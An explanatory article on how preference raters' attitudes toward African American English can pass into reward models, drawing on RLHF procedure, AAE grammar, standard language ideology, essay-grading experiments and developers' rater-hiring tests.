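# How raters' language norms enter reward models through preference data

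## Preference pairs, reward models and the idea of standard language

Developers turn a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant partly by training it on judgements about which of two responses is better. People called raters make these judgements, though sometimes an AI model does so instead. A second program, the reward model, learns from the judgements to score any response numerically, and developers then adjust the assistant until its responses score highly. The assistant can thereby pick up the raters' preferences, which may include language norms, meaning expectations about which forms of language are correct, good or fitting.

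Suppose a rater has to choose between two responses to a user who asks why deserts get so cold at night. One reads: "Desert nights are usually cold because the air is so dry and there aren't any clouds to hold the heat in." The other reads: "Desert nights be cold because the air so dry and it ain't no clouds to hold the heat in." Both give the same correct explanation. The first is in standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and reward. The second is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. (Linguists also write AAL or AAVE for AAE, and some call SAE White Mainstream English.)

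A matched pair is two texts with the same content that differ only in language variety or in particular words. A dialect penalty occurs when the AAE version gets a worse label, grade or reward because of its form. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 answers by school students and made a copy of each, changing only the dialect feature under study. For example, they changed "you is" to "you are" in "Because you is adding 200 and then subtracting 100".

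Raters seldom face such a clear choice in ordinary work. They mostly compare responses written by language models, and Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that preference datasets underrepresent AAE. So a reward model that gives AAE low scores might have learned to do so from raters who disliked it, or been trained on too little of it.

### From a choice to a score

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the standard procedure into four stages: tuning on example answers, collecting preferences, fitting the reward model, and tuning the assistant against it. The best-known early account is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers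 tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred.

The method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model and is trained for a single pass on human-labeled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels may also come from experts, automatic checks of whether a task succeeded, or an AI judge (a language model that supplies preference labels or grades). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) mentions combining human labels with labels from a carefully prompted model as usual practice.

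*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, on which two reasonable raters may disagree. A rater may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. The label does not record the rater's reasons, so someone who rejected the AAE answer as ungrammatical and someone who rejected it because they did not understand it would produce the same label.

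To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the SAE answer about deserts (A) a score of 2 and the AAE answer (B) a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose the SAE answer is 1/(1+exp(-1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

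Fitting works backward from the raters' choices to the scores. The reward model starts with poor scores, and for each pair the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the SAE answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the AAE answer, so the second label would change the scores more. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss over all pairs. If 100 raters judged the desert pair and 73 chose the SAE answer, the loss would be smallest when the gap between the scores was the logarithm of 73/27, which is very nearly 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book mainly about another kind of generative model, describes training in general as moving the predicted win rates until they match the human ones.

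Real datasets rarely have 100 raters per pair. The reward model has to find features that correlate with winning across many pairs, and it then applies them to responses no rater has seen. Ideally, correctness is one of these features, but length and grammar could be others. The model combines them all into one score, which it normally produces at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the response. A developer who looks at the score cannot tell how much of it comes from what the response says about deserts and how much comes from the word "ain't".

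Pooling many raters does not remove their norms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), combining many evaluators' comparisons yields a single score that depends on who was sampled and how the method weights them, rather than a neutral "human preference." Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

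In the last stage, developers tune the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A second term in the objective penalizes the policy for drifting far from its starting version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The reward model replaces the raters here, and a slight but consistent preference among them can affect the policy more than its size suggests. In a popular variant, direct preference optimization, developers skip the separate reward model and tune the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so the raters' choices still shape the policy.

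### Dialect features and errors

A rater who rejects "Desert nights be cold" has caught an error only if the sentence breaks the rules of the variety that the speaker is using. Linguists use "variety" to mean a system of grammar, sounds and vocabulary that a group of speakers shares. Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, prefer this word to "dialect" or "accent" for less standardized forms, so as not to rank them below the standard one. A dialect feature follows the rules of the speaker's own variety, though it may break those of another. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, compares this to French speakers calling London "Londres", which is not a mistaken version of the English name.

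The AAE answer about deserts contains three well-documented features: habitual be, negative concord and the absent copula. The copula is the linguists' name for the verb "to be" in forms such as "is" and "are". The examples below of the first two features come from the *Survey chapter* on African American English in an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, and the example of the absent copula comes from Siedahmed and colleagues.

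| Feature | Example | Meaning in SAE | In the desert answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual be | Sue be singing | Sue usually sings | Desert nights be cold |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems | I don't ever have any problems | it ain't no clouds |
| Absent copula | She busy | She is busy right now | the air so dry |

Most of the evidence that these are rules, and not carelessness, comes from what speakers of AAE do not say. They can leave out the copula in "the air so dry", but they keep it at the end of a phrase, as in "you know how dry the air is". They also keep it in the past tense, under stress, in the negative and after "I". Pullum points out that nobody shortens the song line "I'm your puppet" to "I your puppet".

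Habitual be has a meaning that SAE needs an adverb to express. "She busy" means that she is busy now, while "She be busy" means that she is usually busy. The *Survey chapter* reports that speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because the location of a single fixed pool cannot recur from occasion to occasion.

Critics of negative concord usually object that two negatives make a positive. Pullum replies that, by this rule, "I ain't never seen nothin' like it" should be acceptable because it has three negatives. Standard Italian requires the same pattern, and nobody considers it illogical there. "Nobody telephoned" is "Non ha telefonato nessuno", word for word "not has telephoned no one".

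Speakers and writers can therefore make grammatical mistakes in AAE too. In 1996 the Washington Post columnist William Raspberry, who was Black, made fun of the dialect with an invented cab driver who says "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" The driver means right now, so the habitual "be" is a mistake. Pullum counts several more mistakes in 32 words of dialogue. A response in AAE may contain errors of this kind, and a rater who knows the variety would have good reason to mark it down for them.

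### Standard language ideology

Standard language ideology is linguists' term for the belief that one variety of a language is inherently correct and that the others are deviations from it. James and Lesley Milroy did much to establish the concept. Their book *Authority in Language* traces how English acquired a standard and how people came to discriminate against low-status and ethnic minority groups over the way they speak. Curzan and colleagues use a definition that begins "a bias toward an abstract, idealized language". Dominant institutions impose and maintain this ideal, which takes writing as its model and draws mainly on the speech of the upper middle class.

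The theory matters for raters mainly because it holds that people who believe in a standard language do not experience this as a belief. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares "I seen it" with "I saw it". Nearly everyone in a country with a standard language, including very educated people, finds the first plainly wrong and sees no need to justify this. If pressed, they may say that "seen" is a participle, but Milroy regards that as a reason found afterwards. If the standard had settled on "seen", "I seen it" would be correct. If Milroy is right, raters could apply the norm while sincerely believing they were judging quality, and asking them whether they are biased would reveal little.

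Lippi-Green goes further in *The standard language myth* and compares standard US English to a unicorn, because people can describe it in detail although it does not exist. The chapter draws on a study by the linguist Dennis Preston, who asked 76 young white students from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct the English there is. The students put their own region among the best. They ranked Mississippi last and agreed about it more than about any other place. The study measured beliefs about places and used no recordings or texts, so it does not show how the students would have judged an actual sentence from Mississippi. It does show that people can share a ranking of speakers without hearing or reading anything those speakers have said.

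In *Undoing Appropriateness*, Flores and Rosa (2015) argue that a "white listening subject" hears the language of racialized people as deficient however closely it follows the standard. The term refers to a way of perceiving speech that is widespread in society, not to any individual white person. On their account, changing one's grammar may do little to change how one is heard. This complicates tests of raters, because a matched pair varies only the grammar, while Flores and Rosa locate much of the problem in who the listener thinks is speaking. Raters comparing a preference pair usually know that a machine wrote both responses. The effect might therefore be weaker than in a classroom, or raters might attach a race to the text anyway, and the theory alone does not settle which.

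A rater may also have an innocent reason to prefer SAE. Milroy grants that a standard language is useful in the way that standard weights and measures are, because more people understand it than understand any local dialect. A rater who picks the SAE answer for that reason is thinking of the reader. Someone who doubts the larger theory, for instance whether all standard languages arise in the same way, can still ask whether raters' labels change when an answer's form changes but its content does not.

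### What a rater might be objecting to

A rater who chooses the SAE answer about deserts could be acting on any of several norms. The most obvious is a penalty for stigmatized grammar, where the rater takes "be cold" and "ain't no" for mistakes and marks the response down. Research on essay scoring suggests that graders also penalize such features, even when the content is the same.

A preference for prestige vocabulary is a separate matter and can affect ratings even when no response contains AAE. A rater may prefer the following answer to the plain SAE one because it sounds educated: "Nocturnal temperatures in arid regions are typically low owing to minimal atmospheric moisture and an absence of cloud cover." Milroy treats prestige and stigma as two sides of one thing, and words and forms take both from the standing of the people who use them. A dataset can still show one without the other,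 though. If raters all chose the grander of two SAE responses, a reward model would learn to favour such words, but their choices would not be evidence of how they treat habitual be.

A rater can regard AAE as good English and still not want it from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and others in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot below an SAE one on trustworthiness and on how well it suited its role. They also raise the worry that a company's product might appropriate the variety, and a clumsy imitation like Raspberry's would not ease that worry. Rejecting an AAE response therefore does not by itself prove contempt for AAE. Flores and Rosa would probably reply that "fine at home, wrong for this setting" is the old ideology in politer form, and Curzan and colleagues say that speakers of all varieties tend to accept that ideology. A rater may feel no contempt for AAE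 and still have accepted the ideology. The difference between preferring SAE from a chatbot and thinking AAE is incorrect still matters to someone designing an assistant, because a user's wish for answers in SAE deserves respect in a way that a mistaken belief about grammar does not.

Users also write prompts in AAE, whatever variety the assistant replies in. Mire and colleagues separate the prompt's variety from the response's in their tests of reward models. They compare the scores of an AAE response and an SAE response to an AAE prompt, then repeat the comparison with an SAE prompt. A model that penalises AAE responses in general should score them lower with both prompts, while one that rewards matching the user should favour the AAE response to the AAE prompt and the SAE response to the SAE prompt.

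A prompt in AAE can also lead to a bad label when both responses are in SAE. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord be cutting the heat off. What can I do?" The habitual "be" means that this keeps happening. One response explains how to document repeated outages, while the other reads a little more smoothly but treats the problem as a single breakdown. A rater who does not know habitual "be" may well choose the smoother response, even though it is less useful to the tenant.

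## How essay graders score nonstandard English

The most direct experiment on how graders treat AAE is reported in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012). The researchers placed altered essays among those being graded for Georgia's Regents' Writing Exam. The graders, who did not know about the study, failed essays with AAE features more often than essays with the same content and other kinds of error.

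### The Georgia experiment

Students in Georgia's public universities had to pass the exam to continue their studies. They had one hour to write on a topic such as whether longer life expectancy is a blessing or a curse. Graders gave each essay a 1 (fail), a 2 (pass) or a 3 (high pass), and a student needed a pass from two of three graders. The graders scored holistically, reading quickly and giving one overall mark instead of separate marks for content, organization and grammar. They chose the mark by comparing the essay with two model essays on the borders between the grades.

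Johnson and VanBrackle took three student essays from earlier years: one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had earned a high pass. They corrected the surface errors, then made three versions of each essay by inserting eight new errors into each version. The new errors were typical of AAE writers in the first version, of people learning English as a second language in the second, and of SAE writers in the third. (Johnson and VanBrackle know that linguists class the AAE forms as dialect features, but call them errors because graders do.) The handwriting was the same in all three versions.

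| Version of the middle essay | Some of the eight errors |
|---|---|
| AAE | "It important that you are disciplined"; "hisself"; "my brother friends" |
| Second-language | "Is important that you are disciplined"; "will set up you for failure" |
| SAE | "distraktions"; a comma splice; an unnecessary comma in "success, and failure" |

The exam's administrator added the nine essays to the normal online queue. The graders had graduate training in English, and most taught writing part-time. They earned $1.25 per essay, and the system locked out anyone who misjudged too many hidden check essays, so they had a reason to read carefully. The nine essays received 430 ratings. In 72 cases a grader had already rated the same essay, and merging these repeats left 358 ratings. Only eight were 3s, so Johnson and VanBrackle counted 2s and 3s together as passes.

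They reported the results as odds ratios for failing. A ratio above 1 means that the AAE version did worse.

| Essay | AAE against second-language errors | AAE against SAE errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low (had failed) | 4.2 | no significant gap listed |
| Middle (had passed) | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High (had earned a high pass) | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The penalty was large enough that a better essay with AAE features was more likely to fail than a worse one with second-language errors. The odds of failing for the low essay with second-language errors were 0.3 times those for the middle essay with AAE features. For the middle essay with second-language errors, the odds were 0.2 times those for the high essay with AAE features.

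### What an odds ratio of 6.1 means

Johnson and VanBrackle write that the middle AAE essay was 6.1 times "as likely to fail" as the SAE version. An odds ratio does not mean that. The odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing:

odds = p/(1-p)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of graders failed the SAE version. The odds of failing are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 6.1 gives odds of 1.525 for the AAE version, which is a probability of 1.525/2.525, or about 60%. The AAE version would then be about three times as likely to fail, not 6.1 times, which would require 122% of graders to fail it.

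The same odds ratio can correspond to quite different gaps in failure rates, and it comes close to "times as likely" only when failure is rare. If half the graders failed the SAE version, a ratio of 6.1 would mean that 86% failed the AAE version, which is less than double. If 5% of graders failed the SAE version of the high essay, the ratio of 9.1 would mean that about 32% failed the AAE version, a little over six times as many.

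The estimates are also rough, because each version had only about 40 ratings after merging. If 8 of 40 graders failed one version and 24 of 40 failed the other, the odds ratio would be 6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to about 16. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 6.1 and 9.1 is not reliable.

### Grave errors and slight ones

The AAE errors may simply have been worse. Johnson and VanBrackle concede that a grader may mind a comma splice less than a wrong verb form, whoever wrote it. They reply that graders are unlikely to have generally overlooked punctuation, because each essay had eight errors and about 45 ratings. This reply is weak, because if most English teachers think verb forms matter more than commas, collecting more ratings will not make the two kinds of error equally serious.

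The exam's scoring rules make the problem worse. They allowed a passing essay "a few serious grammatical errors and several mechanical errors", while "several serious grammatical errors" could be enough to fail one. Most of the AAE features would look like grammatical errors to a grader who did not know the variety, whereas the SAE errors in the middle and high essays were mostly in spelling and punctuation. A grader could therefore have followed the rules and failed more AAE versions without any special dislike of AAE. But the rules did not list which errors were serious, so graders had to decide that themselves. If a grader counted "hisself" as a serious error, standard language ideology is an obvious possible source of that judgment.

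The SAE errors in the low essay were more a matter of grammar than those in the other two essays, and two of them, "has" after a plural subject and "was" where the subjunctive calls for "were", also appeared in the AAE version. Johnson and VanBrackle list no significant gap between the low essay's two versions, and their other figures imply an odds ratio of about 2.1. (Compared with the high SAE essay, the odds were 15.6 times as high for the low AAE essay and 7.5 times as high for the low SAE essay.) The gap was smallest where the two sets of errors were most alike, as one would expect if part of the penalty came from the gravity of the errors, although three essays are too few to establish a pattern.

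The comparison with second-language errors is more convincing, because those errors were mostly grammatical as well. The middle essay contains a closely matched pair of sentences. The AAE version has "It important that you are disciplined", and the second-language version has "Is important that you are disciplined". Each omits one small word, and both are clear. Graders marked whole essays, so the effect of either sentence is unknown, but the AAE version had 7.6 times the second-language version's odds of failing. A sceptic could still say that a missing article is easier to read past than "hisself", and Johnson and VanBrackle did pick features that readers would notice.

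The experiment has two other limits. The AAE versions contained a few slips that are not dialect features, such as the apostrophe in "Study's have shown", and a grader who knew AAE well could reasonably object to those. The graders also never saw a version without errors, so the experiment shows how much more AAE features lowered scores than other errors did, but not how far an AAE essay would score below an error-free SAE one.

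### Carelessness, and the excuse for learners

Johnson and VanBrackle suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including what graders assume about the writer. A missing article suggests to graders that the writer is still learning English, and most do not expect a learner to write like a native speaker. When an essay that otherwise reads like native English is missing an "is", graders assume the writer knows better and blame carelessness or an unwillingness to write SAE. Johnson and VanBrackle had heard fellow graders call dialect features "lazy" and "careless" and argue that even a few were serious enough to fail an essay. They also cite a 1992 study by Janopoulos in which university staff explained native speakers' errors in the same way.

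If this is right, the graders have the facts backwards, because the learner who writes "Is important" has not yet mastered a rule of English, while the AAE speaker who writes "It important" has followed the AAE rule for leaving out the copula.

The second half of the explanation, that graders go easy on learners, has weaker support. Dividing the reported odds ratios by one another gives the odds of failing with second-language errors relative to SAE errors: about 0.5 for the low essay, 0.8 for the middle one and 2.2 for the high one. On average, graders penalized the learners' errors about as much as the SAE errors. They may have excused learners for errors they would otherwise have judged more harshly than a misplaced comma. But the AAE versions stand out, so a theory of the results has to explain a penalty on AAE more than leniency toward learners.

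Johnson and VanBrackle give at least as much weight to the stigma attached to AAE. Schools have long held up AAE as an example of how not to write, and graders may have absorbed this without conscious hostility. Many teachers have never learned that AAE has rules. Some may even mean well, and fail a student now in the hope that an employer will not reject the student later. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations apply. Johnson and VanBrackle thought contacting the graders afterwards would be too intrusive, so they don't know the graders' reasons or backgrounds.

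### What graders believe about the writer

If graders make allowances for some writers but not others, telling them who wrote a text should change the score. Rubin and Williams-James tested this with teachers in 1997. *Validity Inquiry of Race and Shared Evaluation Practices* (Kelly-Riley, 2024) reports that they wrote a text with features that seemed typical of writers from different countries. They told the teachers that the writer was Asian or Northern European. Johnson and VanBrackle report that the teachers did not penalize either group for its ethnicity and were more lenient with the supposedly Asian writers, apparently because they allowed for the distance between Asian languages and English.

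How much allowance raters make for international writers may depend on how they score. In *How Faculty Attitudes and Expectations toward Student Nationality Affect Writing Assessment*, Lindsey and Crusan (2011) found that staff at two universities in the American Midwest rated international writers lower than American ones when they scored analytically, with a separate mark for each quality, but higher when they gave one holistic score. Holistic scoring seems to leave more room for sympathy, and presumably for antipathy too.

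A belief about the writer's race can affect a grade even when the language is identical. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, by the education researcher David Quinn in Education Next, describes an experiment in which teachers graded a second-grader's writing sample. Its two versions differed only in the names of the child's brother and friend, which were common among either Black or white boys. According to NCTQ, a teacher-quality research group, teachers were nearly 5 percentage points less likely to judge the "Black" version to be on grade level. The gap was 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, but there was none among Black and Latino teachers or among men. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, says that more than 1,500 teachers took part and that their measured racial attitudes did not predict who graded unequally. That fits Milroy's view that asking people about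 their biases reveals little.

The Georgia graders saw no names. They may have disliked the nonstandard forms themselves, or they may have used the forms to picture a Black student and then judged that student. Flores and Rosa would expect the second explanation, and the Georgia data don't rule it out.

### Ordinary student writing

Johnson and VanBrackle put eight features into a short essay. Real students may use far fewer, and the evidence from unaltered essays is much less clear.

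The largest study, a 2022 master's thesis, found no penalty for using AAE. It used a computer program to count grammatical features of AAE, such as multiple negation, in the written part of 21,420 Indiana state tests, and a statistical model to relate race, gender, poverty and the use of AAE to the writing score. Black students scored lower than white students, but greater use of AAE did not explain the difference. Scores rose very slightly with the number of AAE features (b = .05). With so many tests, even a trivial relationship is statistically significant, and according to the thesis this one is too small to matter.

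This is serious counter-evidence, since it concerns real students and has about sixty times as many scores as the Georgia study. Its weakness is the measurement. The thesis itself suggests that the test's directions may have discouraged students from using AAE, and it questions the counting procedure and the model's assumptions. *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students* reviews research that supports the first doubt. Children who speak AAE use fewer of its forms in writing than in speech, and the most stigmatized ones, such as "ain't", multiple negation ("don't never") and habitual "be", become especially rare. If hardly any students write these forms on a state test, a program that searches for them will find few instances to relate to the scores.

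According to the same review, high achievers tend to pick up the shift to SAE without being taught, while students who struggle academically may keep more AAE in their writing. Essays with more AAE should then tend to score lower even if graders do not mind AAE at all. A good measure of AAE should therefore have at least that negative relationship with scores, but the relationship in the Indiana result was slightly positive, which suggests that the program was sometimes counting something else.

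Wylie and Szpara (2003), in *Writing Differences in Teacher Performance Assessments*, also found AAE features to be sparse in formal writing. They were looking for a possible source of bias in the scoring of portfolios that experienced teachers submit for certification by the National Board for Professional Teaching Standards. The Board's assessments had produced worse results for some racial groups, as Ladson-Billings notes in *The Validity of National Board for Professional Teaching Standards (NBPTS)*. Wylie and Szpara went through 32 written commentaries by hand, 18 from African American candidates and 14 from European American ones. AAE features were less common than other departures from edited English, and they clustered in the work of a few likely AAE speakers. The sample was too small to show whether these features lowered scores.

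Kelly-Riley examined a writing portfolio that Washington State University required of its students. On the timed essay, 47.1% of Black students and 31.5% of white students received a "Needs Work" mark. To find out why, she had 33 trained graders score portfolios on many qualities, then used regression to see which of these predicted the score for overall quality. The student's race did not predict it. On the timed essays, the graders' impressions of the student's intelligence and comfort with writing accounted for 61% of the variation in quality scores.

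Neither half of that finding is strong evidence. A grader who has just read a good essay will naturally think its writer intelligent, so the essay's quality may explain both the impression and the score. The analysis also coded race as a number from 1 (American Indian) to 5 (white). The groups have no natural order, and a regression that treats these numbers as a scale can easily miss a penalty that falls on one group. Grammar did help predict the scores, but adding a separate rating for the use of SAE did not improve the prediction.

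The Georgia and Indiana results can both be true. Graders may mark down essays full of AAE features, but if few students write such essays, the penalty explains little of the gap between Black and white students as groups. It would still matter a great deal to the students who received it. The Georgia result is more relevant to preference data because it concerns how people react to AAE when they see it, and developers can decide how often raters see it.

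### Whether standard English belongs in the score

Some people would say the Georgia graders were doing their job. A writing exam tests whether students can write, and for most universities and employers that includes writing SAE. Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct, and they call variation in scores caused by anything else construct-irrelevant variance. Graders introduce such variance when they mark down an essay because they dislike the handwriting. Marking down "hisself" introduces it only if standard grammar is not part of the construct, and the Georgia scoring rules plainly made it a part.

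Charles Nash, a Black administrator who helped create the exam, defended it along these lines in the 1970s. In 1974 only 37% of students at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4% across the university system, and the federal government threatened to sue. Critics compared the exam to the literacy tests once used to keep Black people from voting. Nash replied that the exam existed to find and correct weaknesses, and that leaving them alone would be "far more racist". Under the professional standards for testing, which Kelly-Riley quotes, a difference between groups does not by itself prove a test unfair, though it should prompt a closer look.

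Writing teachers have a similar argument. NCTE (2021), the US association of English teachers, recounts an exchange between the literary scholar Stanley Fish and Vershawn Young, who studies African American language. Fish wants students to learn standard English because other dialects leave them open to prejudice. Young answers, in AAE, that prejudiced people are at fault: "Black English dont make it own-self oppressed." On this view, requiring SAE reinforces the prejudice that makes SAE necessary. NCTE also describes a middle position, in which teachers teach academic English, let students use their own varieties in class and talk openly about why academic English has more power.

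Someone who agrees with Fish and Nash can still object to the Georgia scores. If the essays are being scored for command of SAE, "Is important that you are disciplined" falls short just as "It important that you are disciplined" does. Graders who fail the second essay much more readily than the first are measuring something besides command of SAE. A defender might argue that native speakers should meet a higher standard because they have had more chance to learn, but a grader who applies that standard is scoring the writer's presumed effort, which the rules did not require graders to judge.

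The argument for counting standard English in the score is also weaker when the assignment tests something else. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, studied eighth-graders who explained the physics of roller coasters. In one of their examples, a roller coaster cart "go down to the hill" and its kinetic energy "begin to increase". The verbs lack their standard endings, but the physics, which is what a science teacher wants to assess, is right. Kim and colleagues therefore call it unfair to lower the score for such features. Their automatic grader, which checks for six ideas about energy, did not lower scores for them.

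Human teachers may find this separation harder. Sedlacek, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and linguistic ideologies and formative assessment practices of U.S. science teachers*, asked 387 science teachers to grade three short, accurate explanations of cell division. The first was 22 words of textbook vocabulary. The second was longer and plainer, and contained one habitual "be" ("Cells always be dividing to heal cuts"). The third was longer still, with misspellings and a missing comma but no AAE. The teachers also answered survey questions about how strongly they believed that students should use formal scientific language, such as whether a student who lacks the technical term for a concept has not understood it.

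Teachers who held this belief more strongly gave lower grades to both of the plainer explanations and thought their writers understood less, but they inferred more understanding from the textbook explanation. The effects were modest but consistent, with standardized coefficients between about 0.15 and 0.26. They show how a norm about wording can affect a judgement about knowledge. These teachers were also more likely to believe that race is a biological fact and less likely to regard AAE as a valid form of English.

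The study did not find a clear penalty for AAE. After reading the explanation with a single habitual "be", 24% of teachers commented on grammar, spelling or punctuation, about as many as the 20% who did so after reading the one with several other errors. The difference could be chance (p = .098). In an earlier study by the same group, trainee teachers with stricter beliefs about language tended to correct habitual "be" and overlook the other errors, but that study had only 65 participants, and the larger one did not find this pattern. The explanations also differed in length and vocabulary, and a single AAE feature is a weak test.

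### From essays to preference pairs

A rater choosing between two chatbot responses has a task rather like that of the Georgia graders. Both make a quick overall judgement and, unless the instructions are specific, decide for themselves how much grammar should count. The Georgia graders also made a kind of comparison, since they asked whether each essay was better or worse than a model essay. Some examiners now score writing entirely by comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two scripts and a statistical procedure turns the choices into scores (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*). This method closely resembles a reward model, and examiners have the same worry about it, that judges might attend to features that may not be part of the skill being assessed. *Exploring the Validity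 of Comparative Judgement* (2022) investigated whether they do, looking at features such as handwriting, spelling and grammar.

A dialect penalty could be larger when raters compare two texts directly than when they score each one separately. A grader who mildly dislikes habitual "be" may still give both versions of an essay a 2, because the scale is coarse and neither version is near the cutoff for another score. For a rater choosing between the SAE and AAE answers about desert nights, the only difference is form, so a mild dislike is enough to decide the label. When the responses also differ in content, the same dislike may not affect the label, because the rater can see that one is wrong.

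The best evidence on whether side-by-side comparison increases the penalty for nonstandard English comes from language models, not people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English, with Standard American English (SAE) versions of the same meaning, and had three models rate them for traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation, first one at a time and then in pairs. The models favoured SAE either way, but the gap was generally wider in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by about half. Some other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently. Human raters might behave differently, and the experiment asked about traits instead of which text was better, but it gives some reason to expect that a penalty measured one essay at a time would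 understate the penalty in paired comparisons.

The biggest difference between the two settings is who wrote the text. Raters know that a machine wrote both responses, and it makes little sense to call a machine lazy or to excuse it because English is its second language. If the Georgia graders were mainly punishing carelessness, raters should be more tolerant of AAE than the graders were. If the graders had learned to see AAE as bad English, raters should penalize it too, and might do so more heavily because they could mistake "the air so dry" for a malfunction. Researchers could test this by showing people the same matched pairs and telling half the people that students wrote the texts.

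The Georgia graders also had a reason to count standard form that a chatbot rater lacks, because their exam existed partly to establish that students could write SAE. A rater judging an explanation of desert weather is closer to the science teachers, who cared mainly about the explanation. A chatbot has no future employer to impress, but it does have a company behind it. Johnson and VanBrackle cite a 2001 study by Beason in which business executives worried that readers would judge a company by an employee's errors. A rater who thinks of the chatbot as a company's representative may hold it to workplace norms and reject an AAE response that the same rater would accept from a student.

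## How preference raters are hired and instructed

A rater who holds a chatbot to workplace norms may only be following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters evaluating OpenAI's finished models ask themselves, in borderline cases, "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters also ticked a box if a response seemed inappropriate for such an assistant. A rater who expects SAE from customer service could reject the AAE answer about desert nights on either ground. Norms can also enter through less obvious decisions, such as which country to recruit in and which labels to discard.

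### Where the raters live

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited its early raters mostly in the United States. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers "invited master-qualified US-based MTurk workers" (MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks). They had also tried workers from other countries and thought the data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and one was Black. These figures make it unlikely that many of the busiest raters grew up speaking AAE, although race is a poor guide to who speaks it.

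OpenAI's raters were more international. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. A rater who learned English at school in Manila or Dhaka has probably had much practice with a standard variety and little contact with habitual "be". Such a rater might reject an AAE response because it is unfamiliar, without holding any view about AAE speakers.

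*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA with more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Two outside vendors recruited and managed the raters. Among those who rated general prompts, 57.3% were in the US, 16.9% in the UK and 10.8% in Canada. The breakdown gives only location, so it doesn't distinguish a US rater who speaks AAE at home from one who has never heard habitual "be".

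### Tests of writing and agreement

Developers often treat good writing as a sign of good judgement. Anthropic's researchers, for example, conjectured that "crowdworkers who wrote well" and had more interesting conversations with the model would be better at choosing between responses. They therefore spot-checked the raters' writing, mainly for sophistication and variety, and did not select raters by the quality of their labels. A reader who holds standard language ideology could easily mistake AAE for a lack of sophistication, although the researchers do not report counting nonstandard grammar against anyone.

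Meta used formal tests to select raters for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style in three timed sections, and candidates who scored below 90% on the opening section could not continue. Raters also wrote example answers, and reviewers approved only work "free of grammatical, spelling and other writing errors", though they could correct small mistakes themselves. These corrections could affect the policy more directly than any preference label, because developers tune the policy to imitate the example answers.

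A grammar test tells new raters what their employer counts as correct. If one of the questions offered "it ain't no clouds" as a wrong answer, candidates would have learned to treat the sentence as an error before they rated anything. Meta published the pass marks but not the questions, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. The test does not select people who look down on AAE, because many AAE speakers know the rules of SAE very well, and someone can know a rule without thinking less of those who don't follow it.

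Developers also test whether candidates make the same choices as their own staff.

| Developer | Test of the candidate's writing | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 | Soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text |
| Anthropic | Spot-checks of conversations with the model | None |
| Meta | Timed language test, plus written answers to prompts | 80% on a 42-question test, then more than 26 of 31 questions |

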